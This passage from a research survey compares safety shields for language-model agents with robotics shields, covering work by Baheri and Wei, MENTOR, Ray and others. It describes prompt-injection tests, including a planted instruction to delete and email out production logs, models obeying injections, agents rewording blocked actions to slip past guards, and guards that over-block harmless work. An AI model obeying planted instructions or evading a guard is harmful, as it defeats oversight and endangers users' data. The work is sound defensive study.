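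Some of the facts the game needs arrive as free text. Before the first call, a language model, which the paper calls the labeller, turns the employee's request into a structured record (Toronto, Chicago, business class, not urgent). When a tool replies in free text, the labeller chooses one label from a short list fixed in advance, or none. For the distance check, the labels are "under 500 km" and "at least 500 km". Everything after the labelling is deterministic. The trip is 700 km, so the agent may fly, but if it tries to book business class, the shield blocks the call and suggests the same one in economy.

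The structure closely matches the taxiway shield. TaxiNet reduces an image to one of fifteen states, and a table determines which actions are allowed in that state. Here, a language model reduces a paragraph to one of a few labels, and a game determines the allowed actions. A fixed rule applied to a label is also more consistent than a model that judges each action afresh. DynaGuard, which judges actions this way, stopped the initial business-class request in 12 runs and let it through in 2. In another task, it blocked 50 calls in a row because it had misread the manual.

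The researchers tested the shield on collections of tasks with their own manuals and tools. They ran each task five times and counted it as passed only if all five runs succeeded. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed by two small commercial models in four domains, with standard errors of 5 to 8 points.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini, no shield | GPT-5.4 mini, shield | Claude Haiku 4.5, no shield | Claude Haiku 4.5, shield |
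|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

Weaker models gained more on a second benchmark. Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters, passed none of the banking or healthcare tasks without the shield. With it, the model passed 76 per cent in banking and 85 per cent in healthcare. The pass rate of the stronger Qwen3.6 rose from 82 to 90 per cent in banking and from 87 to 92 per cent in healthcare.

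A run can fail because the agent broke a rule or because it didn't finish the task, so a 40 per cent pass rate doesn't mean that 60 per cent of tasks ended in a breach. Some of the gains are also in consistency. On the airline tasks, Haiku succeeded in 67 per cent of single runs with and without the shield, but it passed all five runs more often with it.

A separate test measured breaches more directly. Agents had to register patients using the results of earlier lookups, but the benchmark's scorer did not check what they submitted. Of the unshielded Qwen3 runs that the scorer accepted, 68 per cent contained details that did not match the lookups. With the shield none did, because one of its rules checks for an exact match.

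The comparison of labellers is more useful for the degree argument because it varies the part of the shield that corresponds to TaxiNet. The researchers kept the rules fixed and changed the labeller. The entries are the percentages of tasks that passed in all three runs.

| Labeller | Sneaky Sasquatch, Qwen3 agent | Sneaky Sasquatch, Gemma 4 agent | Retail, Qwen3 agent | Retail, Gemma 4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
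| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 79 | 35 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70 | 62 | 39 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for labelling | 68 | 60 | 44 | 28 |
| Five open-weight models without such training | 2–7 | 5–9 | 35–44 | 25–28 |

In the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, the two agents did worse with a shield that relied on a poor labeller than with no shield. Without a shield, they passed all five runs on at least 23 per cent of tasks, so they must have passed three runs at least as often. With the poor labeller, they passed three runs on less than 10 per cent. In retail, the choice of labeller hardly mattered. We can't tell from pass rates whether the retail labels were easier or just had less influence on the outcome, because the comparison doesn't include how often each label was wrong.

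Errors in the safety model matter too. The Qwen3 agent passed all three runs on 64 per cent of the operations tasks when Claude Opus 5 had written the rules, and on 34 per cent when a weaker model, Qwen3.8, had. Both sources of error in the first premise therefore also occur in a shield for a language agent, and better models can reduce both.

*MENTOR* also lists the shield's limitations. The translation of the manual may be wrong, especially where the manual is ambiguous, and the labeller makes the shield's behaviour less predictable. The shield acts only on tool calls and cannot ensure that the agent's natural-language output is correct, so the researchers consider it unsuitable for tasks where the agent must deal with people. Such a shield could enforce the daily cap and the revocation rule for the assistant that sends emails and transfers money, but not the rule about personal data, because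 its text tests only look for fixed strings.

### A risk bound computed from logs

*MENTOR* uses a game without probabilities and proves no bound on harm, but Baheri and Wei do prove one. They start from an agent's transcript, the full record of prompts, calls and replies, which can grow without limit. The designer picks a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as "the agent is in a protected directory" or "the user has confirmed the change", and the current values of those facts become the state. Four facts give at most sixteen states. The actions are a short list of types of tool call, including HALT, which hands control to a human and ends the run.

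The theorem needs four assumptions about this reduced picture:

- **Nothing relevant is missing.** Given the current facts and the action, the rest of the transcript does not change the probabilities of what happens next. This is the defining property of an MDP.
- **Harm is permanent.** Once a harmful call has gone through, the run counts as unsafe whatever happens afterwards.
- **Stopping is safe.** From any state in which harm has not yet occurred, HALT ends the run safely.
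- **The environment responds to the action and not to the agent.** A file system treats "delete" the same way whichever model sent it.

The designer must also know every state a call could lead to, though not how likely each one is. The guarantee breaks if the designer leaves out a state that does occur, while extra states only make the shield more cautious.

The probabilities come from logs of earlier runs. For each combination of state and action, the method compares the logged frequencies with every set of probabilities that might have produced them. It keeps those whose total difference from the logged frequencies is at most

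β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ ) )

where n is the number of logged uses, k the number of possible outcomes (at least two), R the number of such combinations and δ the accepted chance that any of these ranges is wrong. Suppose there are 100 combinations, a call has two possible outcomes, and δ is 5 per cent. With 1,000 logged uses β is about 0.13, so each probability can be off by about 6.4 percentage points. If the logs show harm after 5 per cent of the uses, the calculation has to allow for 11.4 per cent. With 10,000 uses it has to allow for about 7 per cent.

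The shield then works backwards from the end of the run, as threshold shields for robots do. At each step it assumes the worst permitted action and the worst probabilities consistent with the logs, which gives an upper bound on the chance of harm within T steps. The designer removes actions until this bound falls within a chosen risk budget. If the logs contain too few uses of an action in some state, the method allows for any outcome on the designer's list, and the synthesis removes the action if the resulting risk is too high.

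The theorem guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that any agent taking only permitted actions causes harm with probability no higher than the bound, even if it remembers the whole transcript, acts at random or is trying to do damage. An operator can therefore replace the language model without recomputing anything. The bound also accounts for control-based shift, because it already covers whatever states a new agent visits.

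Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid like the drone's, with 49 cells and known probabilities. From 12,000 logged episodes they built a shield with a certified risk of at most 7.2 per cent, and the true worst-case risk was 0.9 per cent. They then drew 100 separate sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk was below the certified limit every time.

The second test is closer to the work of a real agent. In a simulated file system, an agent must change a production file after getting confirmation. It causes harm if it gives itself write access to production before confirmation and then writes or deletes there, or if it deletes files elsewhere and then sends data out. The shields were built from logs of 4,000 episodes in which a careful scripted agent never did either. The shield that treated the logged frequencies as exact therefore gave these hazards a probability of zero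 and certified the system as safe. An adversarial controller then caused harm every time. The shield that used probability ranges blocked about 4 of the 96 combinations of state and action, and the adversarial controller failed to cause harm.

Seven controllers then used this same shield: the scripted agent, and three small Qwen2.5 language models at two randomness settings each. Each controller ran 150 episodes, for 1,050 in all. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, the first file the agent read contained a prompt injection (instructions planted in material an agent reads, meant to redirect it) that told it to delete the production logs and email them out.

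The share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7 per cent without the shield, depending on the controller, and was zero for all seven controllers with it. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate with the shield is below 2 per cent for each controller, and the average over all seven is below 0.29 per cent.

The shield did little harm to performance. Without the shield, the largest model obeyed the injected instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. The shield blocked only the 39 injected deletions, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3 per cent. The middle-sized model improved from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent at the less random setting, because after a refusal it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. At that setting, the smallest model never completed the task with or without the shield.

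This is the strongest evidence for the third premise, but it comes from an easy case for the labeller. The proof assumes the facts are exact, and a program can read the state of the simulated file system directly. No language model had to decide from free text whether the user had confirmed the change. The models are also small, and all the attacked episodes used the same planted instruction.

### The price of missing facts

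Of the four assumptions, the one most likely to fail is that the chosen facts leave out nothing relevant. Suppose that whenever two transcripts lead to the same facts and the agent takes the same action in both, the probabilities of the next state differ by at most η in total. Baheri and Wei prove that the failure then raises the bound on harm by at most Tη/2.

For a run of 20 steps and η = 0.01, the extra risk is 20 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.10. A leak of one per cent, which would be hard to notice, can therefore add ten percentage points to the bound, twice the 5 per cent risk budget that Baheri and Wei set for the file system. If η is 0.1, the extra risk reaches 100 per cent and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

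The designer can check the logs for leaks by testing whether the previous state still helps predict the next one. In the file-system data, none of the 15 combinations with enough data failed this test. When Baheri and Wei deleted the fact that records confirmation, 4 of 7 failed, so the test can catch a real gap.

The test cannot show that η is small, though. The largest difference it measured in the intact file-system data was 0.08, and randomly shuffled data could produce differences of up to 0.20 by chance. The result is consistent with no leak, but also with one much larger than 0.01. The test also covers only one step back and only situations in the logs, while η must cover every transcript the agent might produce. Baheri and Wei write that the test can refute a set of facts but never certify one.

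The assumption that the environment treats all agents alike has a similar weakness. It is reasonable for a file system that receives a path and a command, but it can fail when the agent must ask a person for confirmation. A persuasive model will get a yes more often than the blunt one that produced the logs, even though both took the action "ask". The designer would have to split "ask" into separate actions according to wording, or the certificate would cover only agents that ask in the same way. Baheri and Wei themselves require the action or the facts to record every argument that matters.

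### Guards that learn which situations lead to harm

In both of these systems, a person or a language model has to write down which facts matter. Pandya and colleagues avoid this by training a guard on outcomes. They model the agent's situation as a POMDP in which the agent sees only a text description of the true state, such as a car's position or a bank balance, and its actions are sequences of words. The designer specifies harm as a set of true states, such as collisions or overdrawn accounts, and a margin function measures the distance from that set.

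Pandya and colleagues trained the guard, a language model with about a billion parameters, by reinforcement learning in simulators. It learns to estimate the smallest safety margin the system will ever reach if the system takes a given action now and then does everything possible to stay safe. A negative estimate means harm is unavoidable after that action, so the guard replaces it with the action it estimates to be safest. Control engineers call this a safety filter.

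In the first experiment the agent steers a simulated car past obstacles, using only written distances and angles. When the guard did all the steering, it reached the goal in 77.3 per cent of runs and crashed or left the road in 18.8 per cent. A guard trained with direct access to the true state reached the goal in 85.2 per cent and crashed or left the road in 13.2 per cent, so relying on text lowered the success rate by about eight points. The best of five general-purpose models, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, reached the goal in only 39.5 per cent. But the trained guard was overconfident, and identified only 56 per cent of the actions from which it could not recover.

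In the second experiment, the guard had to keep a shopping cart under 50 dollars by removing at most five items. It succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the model it was trained from. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without any special training, and eight carts are too few to rank the methods.

The third experiment bears most directly on free text. The guard could only give advice, in whole sentences, to a driver played by another language model, which could ignore it. When the guard spoke up only at dangerous moments, failures fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent for a driver with no special instructions, and from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent for one that listened only to urgent warnings. However, the guard's prompt included the correct steering action, so the experiment tested whether the guard could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out what was safe.

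Pandya and colleagues present these results to control engineers as evidence that safety filters can work from text as well as from physical measurements. The results support the third premise, including for actions that consist of ordinary sentences. They come without a proof, however, and the theory assumes that each text description identifies a single true state, the same assumption that had to be dropped for the taxiway shields. The training also needs a simulator that reliably reports when harm occurs, which Pandya and colleagues say remains an open problem for many agent tasks.

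*SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) is one of two other systems that combine hand-built structure with learned numbers. It uses language models to extract logical rules from policy documents. When an agent proposes an action, models and other tools decide which of the relevant facts hold. A Markov logic network then gives each rule a weight and combines the rules into a probability, an approach that descends from earlier work on adding logical reasoning to AI safety filters. The guard compares the probability with and without the action, and allows the action only if the difference is above a threshold. This test borrows from control barrier certificates, a technique for keeping robots within safe limits. Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules are wrong, and treating every rule as absolute would block too many safe actions.

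On their own benchmark of web agents under attack, the system classified about 91 per cent of cases correctly and raised false alarms in about 5 per cent. It was less effective when it ran alongside a working agent. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, it raised the share of completed tasks that followed the policy from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent, so nearly half still broke a rule.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *PROBGUARD*, apply one method to both robots and language agents. They describe each situation with yes-or-no facts, count how often each situation follows another in recorded runs, and use these counts to estimate the chance that a run will stay safe. If the estimated chance is too low, the monitor steps in. With self-driving cars, it gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning at a threshold that caused no false alarms. With simulated household agents, it cut unsafe behaviour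 by 65 per cent when it prompted the agent to reconsider, and the agents still completed 80 per cent as many tasks as before. Wang and colleagues also analyse how much data they need for the estimated probabilities to be close to the true ones. But their model describes the agent and its surroundings together, so an operator who changes the agent may need new recordings. Baheri and Wei's certificate avoids this because it covers every agent that obeys the shield.

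### Can the errors be estimated?

These systems make the third premise hard to deny. Engineers have built shields for language agents using labellers, finite models and lookahead, and the shields improve behaviour in tests. The systems give weaker support for a difference of degree, because a shared design does not show that anyone can estimate the errors a theorem depends on. The table compares the systems with the interval shield for the taxiway.

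| System | Source of the facts | Source of the safety model | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval shield (taxiway) | A learned labeller with a measured range for each error rate | Transitions assumed known | A bound on harm over a whole run |
| *MENTOR* | A language model, error rates not bounded | Rules written by language models | Nothing about the effect of wrong labels |
| Baheri and Wei | Exact checks, assumed correct | Transition ranges estimated from logs | A bound on harm over a whole run |
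| Pandya and colleagues | The guard's own reading of the text | Learned in a simulator | No bound on harm |
| Chen and colleagues | Language models and other tools | Weighted rules from policy documents | No bound on harm |

None of the language-agent systems in the table has both a fallible labeller and a proved bound on harm. The taxiway proof estimates the labeller's errors and assumes the transitions, while Baheri and Wei do the reverse. Neither proof depends on whether the input is an image or text, so a theorem with ranges for both the labeller's errors and the transitions seems a reasonable goal, though neither paper proves one.

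Under the theorem of Baheri and Wei, the language agent is better placed than the aircraft. An agent in a file system satisfies the assumption of exact facts because a program can look up its directory and permissions, while the aircraft does not, because it has to infer its position from a camera. A program can also look up the facts needed to apply the assistant's daily cap and revocation rule. For rules like these, the claim that text has no fixed state is wrong, and the language agent has the easier labelling problem.

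The difficulty starts when a language model has to supply a fact, because Baheri and Wei's allowance for leaks cannot absorb its errors. The allowance depends on the worst transcript, not the average one. Suppose a model decides from a user's message whether a change has been confirmed, and in one transcript in a thousand it takes "go ahead once Dana has signed" as a yes. Writing to production causes harm in that transcript and is safe in the others. The probabilities of the next state differ between the two cases as much as they can, so η is 2, not 0.001, and the bound is useless.

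The interval theorem works with average error rates, and some text labellers could meet its conditions. In the distance check in *MENTOR*, for example, the labeller only has to sort replies into two groups. A designer could collect 1,000 replies with known distances and count the labeller's mistakes. If there were none, the 95 per cent interval for the error rate would run up to about 0.37 per cent. The interval could become wrong if the tool started to phrase its replies differently, but new paint on the taxiway would cause the same problem for TaxiNet. The degree argument therefore succeeds for a narrow labelling task with a stable source, provided that the safety model is also sound.

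The assistant's rule about personal data is harder to fit into the same scheme. The designer of a taxiway shield can measure the aircraft's true position and compare it with TaxiNet's estimate. But before the designer of an email shield can measure a labeller's errors, someone has to decide which emails contain personal data. If two careful reviewers disagree about 8 emails in 100, a measured error rate of 3 per cent depends on which reviewer the designer asked. The theorem needs a range for the error rate, and in this case it is unclear what counts as an error.

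Supporters of the degree argument can reply that robotics has the same problem outside the laboratory. Nobody has exact error rates for a camera in every kind of fog, and the taxiway figures come from a simulator. This reply has some force, because if error rates cannot be estimated for either system, the theorem applies to neither and cannot distinguish them. Beyond showing that a language agent's errors are hard to estimate, opponents therefore need to explain why errors can be estimated for the aircraft, at least under stated conditions, but not for the assistant under any conditions its designers could reasonably state.

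## The case for a difference in kind

Most of the argument comes from two recent works, although neither calls the difference one of kind. Ray contrasts a shield's exact checks with the judge on which a language agent's guard depends. A judge is a model that scores how likely an action is to break a rule, and it can misread what the action means. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of methods for estimating when an agent is wrong, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) write that a shield needs a model of the environment and a safety specification it can check, and that a language agent "typically has neither".

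Ray lists four ways in which language agents strain the classical theory: judges are fallible, many actions are irreversible, actions carry unlimited data, and outsiders' text can steer the agent. Ray handles them with separate theorems and claims no single theorem that covers all four. That fits the definition of a difference in kind, but it is weak evidence, because the interval theorem for the taxiway also relies on an idealisation, that the designer knows the transitions exactly.

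The best-known arguments for a difference in kind are that attackers can write what the labeller reads, that a message can have endlessly many meanings, and that no physical law limits what a message can cause. Two others bear more directly on whether anyone can estimate a labeller's errors. Some labels have no ground truth to check them against, and an agent can react when a guard blocks it.

### The missing model and the missing specification

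Lin and colleagues give a reason for each gap. A language agent's representation of the environment is implicit in its parameters and context. People want its reasoning to be correct, but that is not in general a fact about a state. This leaves a learned estimate of reliability with no formal guarantee.

Lin and colleagues tested how good such estimates are, using four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline based only on the number of steps taken. In all four set-ups, forecasts of success were overconfident late in the run.

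The lack of a model is the weaker half of their claim, because robots often start without one too. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) describes complete and accurate models as rare in reinforcement learning. Its method starts in an unknown environment, learns an MDP from recorded behaviour, builds a shield from that MDP, and repeats both steps. Baheri and Wei's certificate for tool calls also starts from logs. So engineers can often supply a model for either kind of system.

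A missing specification is harder to repair, but Lin and colleagues do not think every rule for a language agent lacks one. They suggest combining shields with uncertainty estimates. Shields would handle failures that a designer can specify in advance, such as irreversible tool calls and breaches of permission, and uncertainty estimates would handle those that a designer cannot, such as confident wrong answers. On this division, only the assistant's rule about personal data has this problem.

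### Labels with nothing to measure them against

TaxiNet's error rate is objective because the aircraft has a position whether or not a camera sees it. Two engineers measuring that position with tapes might differ by centimetres, which hardly matters when the position bands are metres wide.

Suppose the assistant drafts an email that reads "Our colleague in the Leeds office is back at work after her operation." The email names nobody, but many readers would know who she is. Two careful reviewers may disagree about whether it counts as personal data without either making a measurement error.

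Suppose, as before, that the labeller disagrees with the first reviewer about 3 emails in 100 and the two reviewers disagree with each other about 8. The labeller must then disagree with the second reviewer about between 5 and 11 emails in 100. Labelling another ten thousand emails would give more precise estimates of the labeller's rate of disagreement with each reviewer, but the two rates would still differ. On the taxiway, more images narrow the interval around one true rate, whereas here each reviewer gives a different rate and the interval theorem provides no way to choose between them.

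The evidence on how much people disagree is limited. Ray cites a 2026 study by Turan that found only moderate agreement between annotations of risk. Ray also found that a panel of models from seven vendors agreed more with one another than with a benchmark's official labels, but cautions that the models may share blind spots and that only a study with several annotators could show why they departed from the labels. Lin and colleagues similarly note that perfectly correlated votes in a group of agents count as a single vote. These findings do not show how often people would disagree about the assistant's rule on personal data.

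Robotics engineers reply that their labels rest on judgement too. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia et al., 2016) asks what the formal specification of a learned module could be. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) notes that a designer might define "pedestrian" by legs, a torso, arms and a head, but that those terms are no easier to specify in pixels. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls an unambiguous definition "an open issue". The dictionary's "a person going on foot", taken literally, leaves out someone in a wheelchair. The white paper concludes that engineers must treat the training data as part of the specification. The people who label the images then help to decide what "pedestrian" means, much as the reviewers do for "personal data".

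In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, several sensors on an Uber test vehicle detected the pedestrian. But the perception system did not classify her consistently, as Hekmatnejad and colleagues (2022) recount in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*.

However, robotics engineers can often avoid defining a disputed word such as "pedestrian". *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a toolkit for testing systems that rely on learned perception, calls writing a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The toolkit instead tests the whole vehicle against a system-level specification. A rule such as "never hit anything solid" needs no definition of a pedestrian, because a person in the road has a position and a speed however the software classifies her.

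*CAMUS* (2019) points out that nobody can formally determine from an image where the pedestrians are, and that anyone who could do so without mistakes would already have solved the perception problem. Simulators offer another way around this difficulty. The designer places the pedestrian, so the simulator's settings determine both where the pedestrian is and what counts as one.

The second method carries over to language agents. A designer can plant known medical records in a simulated mailbox and count how often the labeller misses them. The resulting error rate is factual, but it covers only cases that the designer found clear enough to plant, which would probably not include the email about the colleague in Leeds.

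The first method does not carry over to the rule about personal data. A car's designer wants to know whether something is a pedestrian mainly to predict and prevent a collision, which an instrument can detect afterwards. For the assistant, whether the email contains personal data is part of what makes sending it harmful, so the designer has no simpler physical event to forbid instead. This difference is the best answer to the pedestrian example because it explains why a vague label can be harmless for the car but invalidate the proof for the assistant.

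It does not separate robots from language agents, though. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that plan with the same large models as language agents. Such a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, and a filter that only enforces physical limits cannot detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous in context. The paper adds that whether people perceive a robot as safe is subjective, personal and dependent on context. A household robot with a rule against frightening visitors has the same problem as the assistant with its rule about personal data.

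### Ways to give a label a referent

Some labels that seem to depend on judgement can be tied to a record. For example, a designer can adopt a policy that only text typed by the user grants authority. Whether the user authorised an action then depends on where the instruction came from.

Ray tested whether judges follow such a policy. For each of 123 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that face prompt injection, Ray presented the final tool call in two contexts. The call, its arguments and the instruction were identical, but the instruction came from the trusted user in one context and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 pairs, as equally risky in 6 and as less risky in 1. A judge with 3 billion parameters scored the unauthorised version as riskier in 15 pairs and tied in the other 108, and one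 with half a billion tied in all 123.

The policy determines the right answer in every case, so the large judge's mistakes can be counted exactly. A program that tracked the source of each instruction could replace the judge. But the policy covers only part of what people mean by authorisation. It does not determine whether a user who typed "sort out the invoices" has authorised a payment.

Other text labels, such as the flight distances in *MENTOR*, have a referent from the start.

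For personal data, an organisation could appoint a final authority, such as its privacy officer, and define a violation as whatever the officer would have stopped. The labeller's error rate is then how often it disagrees with the officer. Alternatively, the designer could widen the interval to cover every reviewer on a chosen panel, from 3 to 11 per cent in the example above. If the theorem's other conditions held, its bound would hold by each reviewer's standard.

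Both repairs fit the interval theorem, so by the test used here they turn this part of the dispute into a difference of degree. But the guarantee then covers what the officer or the panel would call a violation. That is acceptable for a company enforcing its own privacy policy, but less satisfactory for a rule such as "never send anything offensive", where the recipients are strangers and nobody has the authority to decide for them what is offensive. The missing referent remains an obstacle there, because any interval would depend on whom the designer chose to ask.

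### How well 23 judges separated good actions from bad

Even with agreed labels, a designer needs judges that rarely miss violations without blocking too much. Ray's guard blocks an action when the judge's score reaches a threshold set by conformal calibration. The designer collects n actions known to be violations and sorts their scores. To miss at most a share δ of future violations, the designer sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)δ from the bottom, rounded down. With 99 violations and a target of 5 per cent, this is the fifth-lowest score. For a run of H steps, the designer uses δ/H at each step, so that the chance of harm over the run is at most δ.

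The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, and only if the violations in the calibration set are exchangeable with those the agent will propose later.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, counting the 97 from users as compliant and the 35 from attackers as violations. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a judge scores a random violation above a random compliant item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. None was reliably better than the reference judge, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters (0.81), and larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

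These figures do not measure how well judges evaluate tool calls, because the judges saw only instructions, without the call, the earlier steps or the source of the text. The same instruction to book a hotel could count as a violation if an attacker had planted it and as compliant if a user had typed it. A low AUC may therefore reflect missing information as much as poor judgement. Ray regards this as a possible cause but does not claim to have proved it.

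The calibration results look worse, because every one of the 23 guards blocked everything at a target of 5 per cent missed violations. The cause was too few violations in the calibration data, so the result doesn't prove that no judge can be both safe and useful, as someone arguing for a difference in kind might claim. Ray calibrated on half the data and tested on the other half, so each half held 17 or 18 of the 35 violations. With 18, the rule uses the score in position ⌊19 × 0.05⌋ = ⌊0.95⌋ = 0. No such score exists, so the rule would block every action even if the judge never made a mistake. Ray gives the same explanation.

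Calibration at this target needs at least 19 violations in the half used for it, so at least 38 in all. Longer runs need many more. For a 20-step run with a total risk of 5 per cent, the target at each step is 0.25 per cent, and calibration needs at least 399 violations.

At a target miss rate of 10 per cent, the lowest-scoring violation in the calibration half alone sets the threshold. With Gemma 2 as the judge, the guard blocked 78 per cent of compliant instructions (confidence interval 66 to 90 per cent) and missed only about 1 per cent of violations. Because the guard missed far fewer violations than the target allows, its threshold was probably too low, which a single unusual violation is enough to cause. At a target of 20 per cent, it missed 13.8 per cent of violations, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4 per cent, so the test did not confirm that it met the target.

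Small samples do not explain all the over-blocking. Ray also used AgentHarm, a benchmark with five times as many violations (176 harmful tasks, alongside 176 harmless ones). At the 10 per cent target, eight judges still blocked 32 to 84 per cent of the harmless tasks. GPT-4o mini blocked 44 per cent despite an AUC of 0.93.

The judges did far better on a set of 60 labelled tool calls that Ray compiled for the study. With the same target, the 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 3 per cent of the compliant calls and missed about 6 per cent of the violations. The set is too small to be conclusive on its own, but the results suggest that over-blocking depends heavily on how clearly the violations stand out.

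By the test used here, these rates differ in degree, because the same calibration rule produced both the 3 per cent and the 78 per cent. Robot shields also over-block, as the conformal shield did on the taxiway. A difference in kind would require the exchangeability assumption to fail for agents. Lin and colleagues list guarantees for whole runs as an open problem because each step depends on the steps before it.

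### The agent reacts to a block

A refusal gives an agent new information. If the guard blocks an email, the agent may give up, ask the user, remove personal data from it, or try again with the same facts in different words. Recordings made without a guard contain none of these reactions.

Ray proves that such recordings cannot determine how the guarded system will perform. The proof compares two systems, which can be pictured as assistants A and B, each proposing two actions. The judge gives every action the same score, so its scores don't help. Suppose each assistant's first action breaks a rule with probability 0.2. If the guard allows the first action, the second is always harmless. If the guard blocks the first, A's second action is still harmless, but B's breaks a rule half the time.

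Without a guard, nothing is blocked, so the recordings of A and B have the same distribution, and no analysis of them can determine which assistant the designer has. To rule out harm, a guard must block the first action of both. It can then allow A's second action but must block B's. On average, it blocks 0.8 harmless actions for A and 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 for B. Allowing the second action would cause no harm with A but would cause harm half the time with B.

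A second example from Ray shows how far wrong a designer could go. An agent's first proposal gets a high score 40 per cent of the time and a low score otherwise. High-scoring first proposals are violations 80 per cent of the time, and low-scoring ones 20 per cent of the time. If the guard allows a proposal, the run ends. If it blocks the first, the agent makes a second, which always gets a low score. The second is a violation 60 per cent of the time if the first scored high, and 2 per cent of the time if the first scored low.

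Without a guard, the chance of harm is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. If the guard blocks high-scoring proposals and the designer assumes that blocked proposals disappear, the designer will calculate a risk of 0.12. The real risk is 0.36, because the agent's retries add 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A designer who knows how the agent reacts can build a better guard. For a risk of 5 per cent, the best rule that takes the first score into account blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for the best rule that uses only the current score and the step number.

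Ray looked for such reactions by running an agent based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AgentDojo tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work. Every run contained a planted instruction. A guard scored each tool call before it took effect and dropped the call if the score reached the threshold. Each condition had 949 runs.

| | No guard | Judge with 3 billion parameters, threshold 0.5 | Judge with 7 billion parameters, threshold 0.7 |
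|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks | 45 (4.7%) | 4 (0.4%) | 30 (3.2%) |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The guard that used the smaller judge stopped most attacks, but only by blocking most of the agent's work. No attack succeeded in the office tasks even without a guard, yet this guard blocked 85 per cent of calls there and cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent. The guard that used the larger judge blocked far less, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

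Ray then reran the three groups of tasks in which attacks had succeeded and compared paired runs with and without a guard. In 34 of 389 pairs, the attack succeeded only without the smaller judge's guard, and in 5 it succeeded only with it. For the larger judge's guard, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a guard as proof that blocking a call leads the agent into different problems later.

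That conclusion is too strong for these data, because the runs also vary for other reasons. On the same three groups without any guard, 45 attacks succeeded in the first experiment and 38 in the rerun. On the travel tasks, the larger judge's guard blocked no calls, so blocking cannot have caused successful attacks to rise from 8 to 9 or completed tasks to fall from 15 to 13 out of 140. Comparing two unguarded runs pair by pair would show how many of the 5 and the 22 are due to chance. The case for reactions therefore rests more on Ray's proof than on the reruns.

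### Does a robot react too?

Robotics has its own version of the problem, called control-based shift. The interval shield's bound and Baheri and Wei's certificate already cover it. Their worst case includes an agent that responds to a refusal by trying every other permitted action. Ray's proof shows that a designer cannot predict from unguarded recordings how much a guard will over-block, or how safe a guard without look-ahead will be. The proof does not undermine a bound that holds however the agent reacts.

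Proponents of a difference in kind have a good reply. These bounds hold only if the labeller's errors stay within known limits in each state. When a shield turns an aircraft away from the taxiway's edge, the camera sees a different part of the taxiway, but the shield has not changed how the taxiway looks. A language agent, however, writes much of the text that the labeller reads, and after a refusal it can propose the same disclosure in new words. The state in the designer's model is then the same as before, but the labeller may be much more likely to miss the violation, in which case the shield itself has caused a deployment shift.

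Suppose the labeller misses 5 per cent of first attempts, its misses are independent, and the agent makes up to four more attempts after refusals. If the miss rate stays at 5 per cent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If the agent rewords its later attempts and the labeller misses 30 per cent of them, the chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.7⁴, or about 77 per cent. The agent may keep trying without intending harm, because it was trained to finish its tasks. An agent's reaction to a refusal can also be useful. In Baheri and Wei's test, one model responded to refusals by going back for the confirmation it had skipped.

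The same problem affects a shortcut in Ray's method. If the designer calibrates on whole runs instead of single violations, 19 runs of any length are enough for a 5 per cent target. But those runs must be exchangeable with the guarded runs that follow, and they are not if blocking an action changes what the agent does next.

Supporters of the degree view have two replies. The first is to end the run at the first block, as Baheri and Wei's HALT action does. Until then a guarded run is identical to an unguarded one, so recordings of unguarded runs are enough, and the agent has no chance to react to the block. But many tasks are abandoned. If the guard wrongly blocks 3 per cent of harmless calls, about 46 per cent of harmless runs with 20 calls end early.

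The second is to record the number of refusals as part of the state, run the agent with the guard on, and measure the labeller's errors separately for first, second and third attempts. This resembles the repeated learning and shielding in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, and the repeated calibration that Scarbro and colleagues propose for robots. It restores the theorem's conditions if attempts after the same number of refusals are alike. However, the measured rates apply only to one agent's way of rewording, so an operator who replaces the language model has to measure them again. If the agent also adapts its wording to what got through in earlier runs, the rates can change while the designer is collecting the data, and no interval based on past attempts is certain to contain the next attempt's error rate.

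## Do adversarial inputs break the comparison?

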